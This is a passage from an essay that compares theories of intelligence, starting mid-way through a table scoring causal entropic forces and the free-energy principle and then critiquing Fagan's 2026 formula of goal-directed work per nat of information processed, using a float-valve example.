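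| Makes successful advance predictions | No clear success with animals | Only through process theories | Predicted later sessions from the first ten |
| Beats named rivals | No, since agents with ordinary goals also keep options open | No, since feedback control often predicts the same | Not as a test of free energy, since the network equations give the same predictions |
| Predicts interventions | In principle, for example if someone blocks a route | Only through process theories | Yes, for two drugs |
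| Uses independently measured quantities | No established way to measure an animal's horizon | Modellers often infer preferences from behaviour | Partly, since early responses fix the priors |
| States where it fails | Yes, in three cases, but Kappen argues that there are many more | Its supporters have revised the conditions | Applies to a simple network that doesn't act |

The theory of causal entropic forces does better than the free-energy principle on the first test because it makes more specific predictions about what an agent will do, which also makes it easier to disprove.

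### A physical theory from 2026

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes another short formula:

intelligence = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

Fagan measures information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The formula builds on Landauer's principle that erasing information always takes some energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 4 × 10^−21 joules per nat. Fagan extends this principle from energy to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, so that the same measure can apply to brains, computer chips and quantum systems.

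The measure credits an agent with the large effects of its small actions. This seems sensible for a general who gives an order, but it can rate simple devices too highly. For example, a float valve might open a dam's gate when the water gets too high, letting a thousand tonnes of water fall 50 metres and releasing about 490 million joules. If the goal is to lower the water and the valve makes only one yes-or-no decision, it processes less than one nat and gets an enormous score. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof would score much lower, because she processes a vast amount of information and does little physical work.

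Fagan could reply that the score depends on the goal, the scale and the agent's boundary, but someone would then have to choose all three before comparing a valve with a mathematician. The formula also omits the range of goals an agent can reach, which is what makes intelligence general.

Fagan applies the same framework to quantum measurement and gravity, and recovers equations from both fields under certain assumptions. Because these equations were already known, recovering them is weak evidence for a theory of intelligence. One of the newer claims, which nobody will be able to check soon, is that an observer large enough to record the full state of a black hole might collapse along with it if the observer came within about two and a half times the black hole's radius.

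A more useful test would involve ordinary animals and machines. Researchers could fix the goals and boundaries, measure each system's work and information processing, and use the formula to predict which systems will cope best with unfamiliar tasks. To count as an explanation of general intelligence, the formula would have to predict this better than brain size, energy efficiency or scores on existing tests do. It would also have to predict what happens when researchers change how much information a system processes.
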